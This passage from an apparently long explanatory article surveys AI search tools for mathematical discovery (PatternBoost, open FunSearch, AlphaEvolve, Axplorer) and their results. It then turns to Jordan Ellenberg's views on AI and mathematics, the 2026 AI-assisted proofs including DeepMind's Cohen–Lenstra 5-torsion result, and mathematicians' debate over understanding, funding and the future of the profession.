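For general $d$ the total is $2^d+\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-2$. Graham, who had studied the question with Harary, conjectured that this was the minimum. PatternBoost found a way to keep only 81 of the six-dimensional cube's 192 edges, the first progress on the problem in 30 years. In the new graph, some corners have edges toward only one of the two opposite corners. This example refutes the conjecture, but it does not show that 81 is the minimum or how the minimum grows with $d$.

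### An open version of FunSearch

*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) introduced the open version of FunSearch. The user chooses an LLM and writes three short Python functions. To build graphs without squares, for example, "priority" could give each possible edge a number, "solve" would add edges in that order while skipping any that complete a square, and "evaluate" would count the edges in the result. As in the original FunSearch, the LLM rewrites only "priority", so the user can write "solve" to make every solution symmetric.

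The team tested seven LLMs on three problems, including searching for cap sets in dimension 8 and choosing as many points as possible from a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Three evenly spaced points on a line also count as an isosceles triangle.

The third problem came from number theory. An admissible tuple is a list of whole numbers that, for every prime $p$, misses at least one of the possible remainders on division by $p$. The numbers 0, 2 and 6 qualify, but 0, 2 and 4 do not, because they leave all three remainders on division by 3. Number theorists use long tuples packed into short intervals to prove that primes occur close together infinitely often. In the benchmark, a program chooses one remainder for each prime and deletes every number from 0 to 5,000 that leaves that remainder. Its score is how many numbers remain. The starting program always chooses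 the remainder 1, which leaves only 0 and 2.

| Problem | Best known | Best in any run | Average best score, by LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set, dimension 8 | 512 | 448 | 348 to 390 |
| Admissible tuple, 0 to 5,000 | 672 | 582 | 503 to 561 |
| No isosceles triangles, 64-by-64 grid | 110 | 96 | 86.6 to 89.3 |

Each LLM had eight runs per problem, at 50 cents to $20 per run. None matched a record, even though the program behind the 512-point cap set could have been in some of the LLMs' training data. The more expensive LLMs were not consistently better. GPT-4o, the most expensive, had the best average on the isosceles problem but one of the worst on admissible tuples. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 50 cents a run and had the lowest average on all three problems, yet it produced the best single tuple. A long Gemini run for $25 never beat the best of eight short ones that cost $4 in total, so Ellenberg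 and colleagues recommend many short runs. They did these tests in February 2025, with models that are now far behind the best.

Some of the programs also worked on grids of other sizes. A priority function trained only on a 9-by-9 grid beat random choices on much larger grids. It favored points near the edge, which helps because points that are far apart are less likely to satisfy the equation that makes a triangle isosceles. The researchers say this had not occurred to them before they saw the output. Favoring the edge explains only part of the advantage, since the learned function did slightly better than one they wrote by hand to favor points far from the center. When they joined opposite sides of the grid so that it had no edge, a smaller advantage over random choices remained, and they could not explain it.

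### Objects and programs

PatternBoost outputs an object of one size, while FunSearch outputs a program, which a mathematician can read and run at other sizes. On the 64-by-64 isosceles problem, PatternBoost did better, with 110 points to FunSearch's 96. But the comparison is uneven because PatternBoost started from about a million sets of 104 to 108 points, which other search methods had taken roughly three months to produce, and it used far more computing power than FunSearch.

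A program that works at every size can lead to a theorem, as it did in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, by Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026). They wanted pairs of permutations of $n$ objects with a large d-invariant, a number that comes from a polynomial attached to the pair. The best pairs they could construct by hand had a d-invariant of $2n-4$ for even $n$ and $2n-5$ for odd $n$. For about $10, the open FunSearch produced a program that, after a small manual change, constructed pairs with a d-invariant of $2n-5$ for every $n$ they tried.

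They then used AlphaEvolve and scored each program on all values of $n$ from 10 to 50. Overnight, it found a program whose results grew faster than any multiple of $n$. Ellenberg noticed that the program's output had a simple description when $n$ is a power of 2. One of the two permutations reverses the binary digits of each number, so among eight objects, 3 (011) goes to 6 (110). The team proved that for $n=2^m$ the d-invariant is $m2^{m-1}$. For 1,024 objects that is 5,120, while the older construction gives 2,044.

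Williamson (2026), in the Joint Mathematics Meetings lecture *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, described this as the only known case in which AlphaEvolve had provided a solution for general $n$. But the program only suggested the pattern, and the mathematicians had to prove it.

### Scores and encodings

Both methods generate huge numbers of candidates, so they need an evaluator that is fast as well as reliable. In one PatternBoost problem, the goal is to choose points in a three-dimensional grid with no five on a sphere. To add a point, the program has to check it against every group of four points already chosen. This was too slow on ordinary processors even for small grids, so the team had to move the calculation to graphics chips.

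A fast and correct score can still lead the search away from good programs. AlphaEvolve had produced digit-reversing programs earlier in its successful run, but they died out because they did poorly whenever $n$ was not a power of 2. Because the maximum d-invariant never falls as $n$ grows, the researchers could have credited each program at $n$ with its best result up to $n$. They realized afterward that this would have given the early programs a high score.

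Results also depend on how the user presents the problem, often for reasons that nobody understands well. In the isosceles problem, choosing which points to remove from a full grid is mathematically equivalent to choosing which to add to an empty one, but FunSearch's learned rules for removing points did worse on average than random removal. In PatternBoost's work on the problem about squares, about a third of the transformer's strings were invalid until the team added a comma after each row, which cut the share to 5 to 10 percent. Charton and colleagues wrote that "in practice one tries everything, or everything one has time to try."

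Charton later moved to the company Axiom and helped build a faster version. In *Axplorer*, Alfarano and Charton (2026) replaced the long string of zeros and ones with a list of the edges that are present. For graphs with 30 vertices and no squares, the old encoding reached 81 edges after 30 rounds, while the new one reached the optimal 85 in four rounds. They also changed how the transformer samples, so that it stays close to its most likely predictions at first and adds variety once duplicates appear.

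On the 33-vertex problem, Axplorer found a graph with 96 edges in two and a half hours, for $3. PatternBoost's original result had taken more than 100 models and over three weeks, according to Charton (2026), in slides also titled *Axplorer*. PatternBoost was meant to need only modest computing power, and on this problem it fell well short of that, while Axplorer came much closer. Axplorer still needs the local search, because most of the graphs the transformer generates contain squares even late in training. After many rounds it can also get stuck producing copies of one graph with the vertices renumbered, and Charton knew of no obvious solution.

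### Later use

One later project concerned trees, which are connected graphs without loops. For any tree, let $a_i$ be the number of ways to choose $i$ vertices with no two joined by an edge. A conjecture from the 1980s holds that these numbers rise and then fall. Mathematicians had hoped to prove the stronger statement that $a_i^2\ge a_{i-1}a_{i+1}$ for every $i$. In 2023, however, a computer search found exactly two trees with 26 vertices that violate it. The few families of counterexamples that followed all looked alike.

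In *An AI enhanced approach to the tree unimodality conjecture*, Ramos and Sun (2025) used PatternBoost to find tens of thousands more counterexamples, with 27 to 101 vertices and a wide variety of shapes. The early ones had resembled one another only because they were small. None of the new trees contradicts the original conjecture. Ramos and Sun could search up to 30 vertices on their own computers but needed a university's graphics chips to go further. Every run without local search failed. At 60 vertices, the program found 247 counterexamples when the local search tried edges between the best-connected vertices first, compared with 26,766 when it followed the numbering of the vertices.

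Geordie Williamson, a co-author of PatternBoost, has applied it to Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of $+1$ and $-1$ in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. In *Generating Hadamard matrices with transformers*, Williamson, Yacobi and Zinn-Justin (2026) report that their local search found no matrices above order 200 in a reasonable time when it started from random grids. When the transformer supplied the starting points, the search found examples up to order 252. Mathematicians already had at least one matrix of each of these orders, and the smallest order without a known example is 668.

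*Flow-based Extremal Mathematical Structure Discovery* (2026) replaces the transformer with a flow-matching model, a type of generator suited to continuous quantities such as the positions of spheres in a packing. The method typically needs only one to three rounds.

A November 2026 project shows how much FunSearch depends on its fixed "solve" function. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (2026) tried to divide the numbers from 1 to $N$ into five groups so that no group contains two different numbers and their sum. Their "solve" function placed the numbers in order and could not move any of them afterward. FunSearch reached $N = 195$, one short of the best published result. A logic solver that could revise earlier choices reached 207, with help from partial information about another mathematician's solution of the same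 size.

In October, Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues used Axplorer on three geometry problems (*Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions*, 2026). One is to hit every square in a collection of equal squares with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. An easier version allows fractions of lines, as long as the fractions that hit each square add up to at least 1. Computer scientists want to know how large the ratio of the first answer to the second can be, because algorithms often solve the fractional version and then round. The largest ratio anyone had found was 3/2.

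Axplorer failed on all three problems when the researchers applied it directly. They then tried 27 combinations of encoding, local search and scoring on each problem. For the squares, only one combination beat the old ratio. It found 20 squares that need 4 whole lines but only 13/5 lines when fractions are allowed, a ratio of 20/13, or about 1.54. No combination set a record on the other two problems.

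The transformer contributed very little. Across all three problems, it accounted for 2 of the 363 improvements, and the rest came from the initial examples and local search. A transformer about seven times larger did no better in the tests on squares. But the transformer had few chances to contribute, because the set-up called for only 16 samples after each training session, whereas Axplorer's standard configuration for graphs without squares generates 500,000 samples per round.

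More computing time did not help either, because the best examples appeared within the first six hours of each 24-hour run. The next advance came from a person's idea to stop placing squares independently and build them from a "staircase" of overlapping intervals, which forces many squares to share the same lines. Searching among these arrangements raised the ratio to 14/9, or about 1.556.

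## What does Ellenberg expect AI to do to mathematics, and how has that held up?

Ellenberg has expected machines to take over parts of mathematical research since at least 2014, and he has generally expected mathematicians to be fine. He made the argument in a passage of *How Not to Be Wrong* that Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quoted in August 2026. He wrote that many calculations that once counted as research now earn no more praise than adding ten-digit numbers, and that mathematicians had stayed ahead of computers "like action heroes outracing a fireball". If machines took over much of what people now call research, he wrote, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'" He made one exception, for the case where machines completely surpass human mental powers and end civilization.

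The history of class groups fits this well. Tabulating them once took a mainframe and now takes a few seconds on a laptop, but number theorists did not run out of work, because the tables led to the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which occupied them for four decades.

*Shape* (2021) explains how learning machines work. A machine-learning program contains many adjustable numbers, and one can picture its error as height in a landscape with a direction for each number. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction. The book also discusses games that computers have solved. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Ellenberg did not think this made checkers pointless, because its interest comes from people playing imperfectly.

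### Translation, exploration and understanding

Ellenberg made his fullest statement on AI in mathematics in 2023, in his closing remarks at a three-day workshop. He organized the remarks around translation, exploration and understanding. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) summarizes them.

He used "translation" to mean both communication between researchers who think differently and the work of making sense of a machine's output. He said mathematicians had always done this, meeting a strange phenomenon, getting used to it, and only later understanding the structure underneath. He quoted André Weil, who compared number fields and function fields to fragmentary texts in languages that scholars know only from those texts. Ellenberg's work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture depends on the analogy between the two kinds of field.

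Ellenberg described the exploration that AI makes possible as rapid and eccentric. He thought its eccentricity made it valuable, because a machine searches differently from a person working alone.

Ellenberg observed that people often speak of artificial intelligence but not of artificial understanding. He saw deeper human understanding as the main reason to do mathematics. He said that formal reasoning a machine can process should help with this, without replacing informal thought. He also proposed mathematics as a testing ground for interpretability, the effort to understand how machine-learning models reach their results, because mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as an insight.

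Ellenberg told the workshop that he believed in historical incrementalism, and that the future would most likely resemble the past. Machines had long turned parts of mathematics into computation, freeing people to explore further. He said the current work was new "in a way that rhymes with the past". He hoped AI could progress from assisting mathematicians to collaborating with them. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* reproduces another of his remarks from 2023, that the question was "What can machines do for us, not what will machines do to us."

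These statements contain two separate claims. One is that mathematicians will always find work that machines cannot do, and the 2014 argument depends on it. The other is that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, which could still be true if machines proved every theorem.

### Later statements

In 2025 Ellenberg was on a team applying for a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, under Exponentiating Mathematics, its program to speed up mathematics with AI. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can A.I. quicken the pace of math discovery?* quotes him as saying, "We have no intuition yet about which problems are going to be hard." He thought people would learn what AI systems can do by trying to get interesting material out of them. It is not clear whether DARPA funded the team.

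He seems to have said little about AI in public since then. In a February post on *Jordan Ellenberg's Blog* (2026), he recommended LLMs for recovering text from old word-processor files, after Google's Gemini had recovered a parody of *Waiting for Godot* that he wrote at 22. He does not appear to have commented on the major AI proofs that came after the summer of 2026. He does not take a position on AI risk, alignment or regulation in any of these remarks.

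### The proofs of 2026

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models. Mathematicians had chosen questions unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers, was resolved in November. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) quotes an announcement whose author found a proof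 "working with Claude".

The result closest to Ellenberg's own research came on December 2, when Google DeepMind posted its proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The paper proves that the 5-torsion of the class group, the elements that vanish when multiplied by 5, has average size 2 over imaginary quadratic fields. The number of these elements equals the number of maps from the class group to $\mathbb{Z}/5$ that respect addition. One of those maps sends everything to zero, and the rest are surjections. Cohen and Lenstra predicted an average of one surjection, which gives an average size of $1+1=2$.

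According to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the best previous bound was proved by Kannan Soundararajan in 2000. It allowed the total 5-torsion of all fields up to size $X$ to grow roughly like $X^{5/4}$, while the conjectured growth is like $X$. For fields up to a trillion in size, the old bound allowed an average 5-torsion of about a thousand per field.

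The proof came from Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. Cogentic first lowered the bound on the average to a power of $\log X$, then to a constant. It next proved that the average is greater than 1, and finally that it is exactly 2.

The central idea was to avoid working with multiplication by 5 directly. Suppose $x$ is in the 5-torsion, and let $y=2x$. Then $2y=4x=-x$. Conversely, any $x$ and $y$ that satisfy both

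$$2x=y \quad\text{and}\quad 2y=-x$$

also satisfy $5x=0$. Each equation says that three elements add up to zero, namely $x$, $x$ and $-y$ in one case and $y$, $y$ and $x$ in the other. Manjul Bhargava had shown how to represent such a triple by a cube with a whole number at each of its eight corners. The agents could therefore count pairs of cubes that share a face.

Counting them was still difficult. For 3-torsion, the solutions lie on a regular grid, and the volume of a region gives a good estimate of how many it contains. The pairs of cubes lie in a curved seven-dimensional space, where the errors could hide the main term. The agents converted the count into a dual problem. They then used ergodic theory, which studies how a moving point spreads out over a space, to show that the remaining errors average out to zero.

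A second paper deals with 3-torsion in class groups. Let $N$ be the number of nonzero 3-torsion elements in the class group of an imaginary quadratic field. Davenport and Heilbronn's theorem shows that $N$ has an average of 1, but that average could come from a tiny share of fields with enormous values of $N$. The new paper proves that the average of $N^2$ is also bounded. If the bound is $B$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that $N$ is nonzero for at least a fraction $1/B$ of the fields. So 3 divides the size of the class group for a positive proportion of imaginary quadratic fields, and the paper proves the same for real quadratic fields.

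Google DeepMind says that the main theorems of both papers passed the proof checker Lean and that the code will follow soon. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) points out that the papers settle specific predictions but leave the full conjecture open.

The new proof probably does not depend on the theorem of Ellenberg, Venkatesh and Westerland. Neither 新智元 nor Radar Digital mentions their work, and the methods are quite different: the 2016 theorem is about function fields and its proof relies on counting the holes in Hurwitz spaces, while the DeepMind proof counts cubes of ordinary whole numbers.

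### Can mathematicians keep moving on?

Mathematicians could reclassify even this proof as computation, but the word would then mean something different from what it meant in 2014. People knew how to add ten-digit numbers and tabulate class groups before they handed those jobs to machines, whereas nobody knew how to find the average 5-torsion. Carlo Pagano, the number theorist who guided the agents, wrote in the paper that he grasped the key idea only after the agents had finished the proof. Pagano is an expert on such problems, and in March Ellenberg had presented Pagano's earlier work with Peter Koymans as one of three main advances in the field.

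Pagano's next step is closer to what Ellenberg's argument would predict. He turned the idea into a general method for every odd prime and gave it back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of Davenport and Heilbronn's theorem and to obtain the results on 3-torsion. They also lowered the bound on the total 7-torsion to about $X^{1.2758}$, which is still well above the predicted $X$. But even the general method was not purely human work, because an AI system called Aletheia 2 helped him formulate it.

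The episode supports Ellenberg's 2025 remark that nobody knew which problems would be hard for AI. Specialists had thought the conjecture was nearly impossible to prove for 5 and larger primes. The agents settled the average for 5 but not for 7.

Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, has a view very close to the one in *How Not to Be Wrong*. At a press conference with other prizewinners that month, he predicted that mathematicians would supply new theories and frameworks while AI handled technical details. "The AI will get stronger, but then we'll redefine what are technical details," he said. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, and many of them used AI in much this way. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, has it check the literature and fill gaps in proofs, but he starts with his own picture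 of the project and the methods.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, expects this arrangement to end soon. He is confident that AI will shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". When people tell him that AI will never build new theories, he replies that they used to say it would never do mathematics at all, and later that it would manage contests but not research. He also thinks AI may become better than people at asking interesting questions and explaining the answers.

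A defender of Ellenberg's view could point to Tsimerman's word "currently". If mathematicians change what they do, as they have before, machines may surpass them at the old tasks without making them obsolete. That is essentially Deng's answer; Ellenberg himself does not appear to have replied to Tsimerman. The argument fails if AI becomes better at every mathematical task, because mathematicians would then have nothing to move on to. Ellenberg's 2014 exception does not quite cover this case, since machines could outdo every mathematician without ending civilization.

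Events in 2026 gave some support to Ellenberg's belief that the future will resemble the past. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University described one example in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). A week after OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture, human mathematicians used techniques from its solution to settle the otherwise unrelated sum-product problem. Ellenberg had hoped for this kind of collaboration, but it happened in the first half of the year, and the pace has since increased. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, writing about First Proof, thought AI was very likely "bigger than the computer". If he is right, the history of computing may be a poor guide.

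### Understanding as the aim

The claim that mathematics is for human understanding does not depend on what machines can do. Scientific American's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough on Gauss’s riddle, unsolved for 200 years* describes an example from Landesman and Levy's work on the function-field version of the conjecture. When their computer calculations grew too large to finish, they worked through the partial data by hand and found a pattern. This gave them a proof, but Levy was uneasy about it. He wanted an argument where, once a reader sees how it goes, "there's no way it can possibly fail". After another month he found an algebraic reason why their method worked. The two then used the new framework to prove function-field versions of two more major conjectures.

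A proof checker would have removed the worry about an error without supplying the reason. Akshay Venkatesh, Ellenberg's co-author on the 2016 theorem, questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. On the Quanta panel, he compared his work to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. He did not object to machines producing interesting mathematics, but he expected their use to change what mathematicians value.

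Terence Tao argued in a lecture at the congress that AI can now separate solving problems from understanding them, which used to go together. He also argued that mathematicians are very close to having a major result that a machine has verified and no person can explain. The 5-torsion proof came close to being such a result until Pagano worked out the idea behind it.

Producing theorems faster than people can understand them can also damage a field. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that he had rapidly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but had done much less well at communicating his ideas. Other mathematicians left the subject, and Thurston, who had assumed that people wanted answers, learned that they wanted personal understanding more. Timothy Gowers has warned that AI could do something similar to most of mathematics,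 leaving a vast literature with no community of experts who understand it.

Litt is more hopeful. He imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and guides who could find and explain any of them. He thought mathematicians there would immediately start asking questions and keep working until they understood the answers. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Mathematics of the Future*. They therefore want departments to judge job candidates on talks, discussion and collaborative work as well as papers, since an LLM can now produce a decent result within an hour.

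Ellenberg's 2023 remarks belong on this side of the debate. He believes that human understanding is the main purpose of mathematics, though it is others who have argued that this would still justify the profession if AI surpassed people at everything. Litt's library shows why someone might still want to study mathematics, but not why a government or university would pay them to. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Quanta panel that people were already using AI as a pretext for cutting science funding, and that he worried most about younger mathematicians.

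Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, objects to companies mechanizing mathematics. He pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. An essay in Boston Review treats the issue as one of labor, describing mathematical research as one of the few remaining kinds of unalienated work, which people do because they enjoy it. The essay raises the question of how much longer that can last.

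This objection matters for Ellenberg's question of what machines can do "for us", because the companies that own the machines may not want what mathematicians want. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking, like spectators, what will happen to it. Ellenberg could point to PatternBoost and the open version of FunSearch, which let mathematicians choose their own problems and run the search themselves. He does not seem to have made that reply to Harris, and it has become harder to defend, because the open FunSearch still needs an LLM, usually a commercial one, and the agents that proved the 5-torsion result ran on a model that Google has not released.
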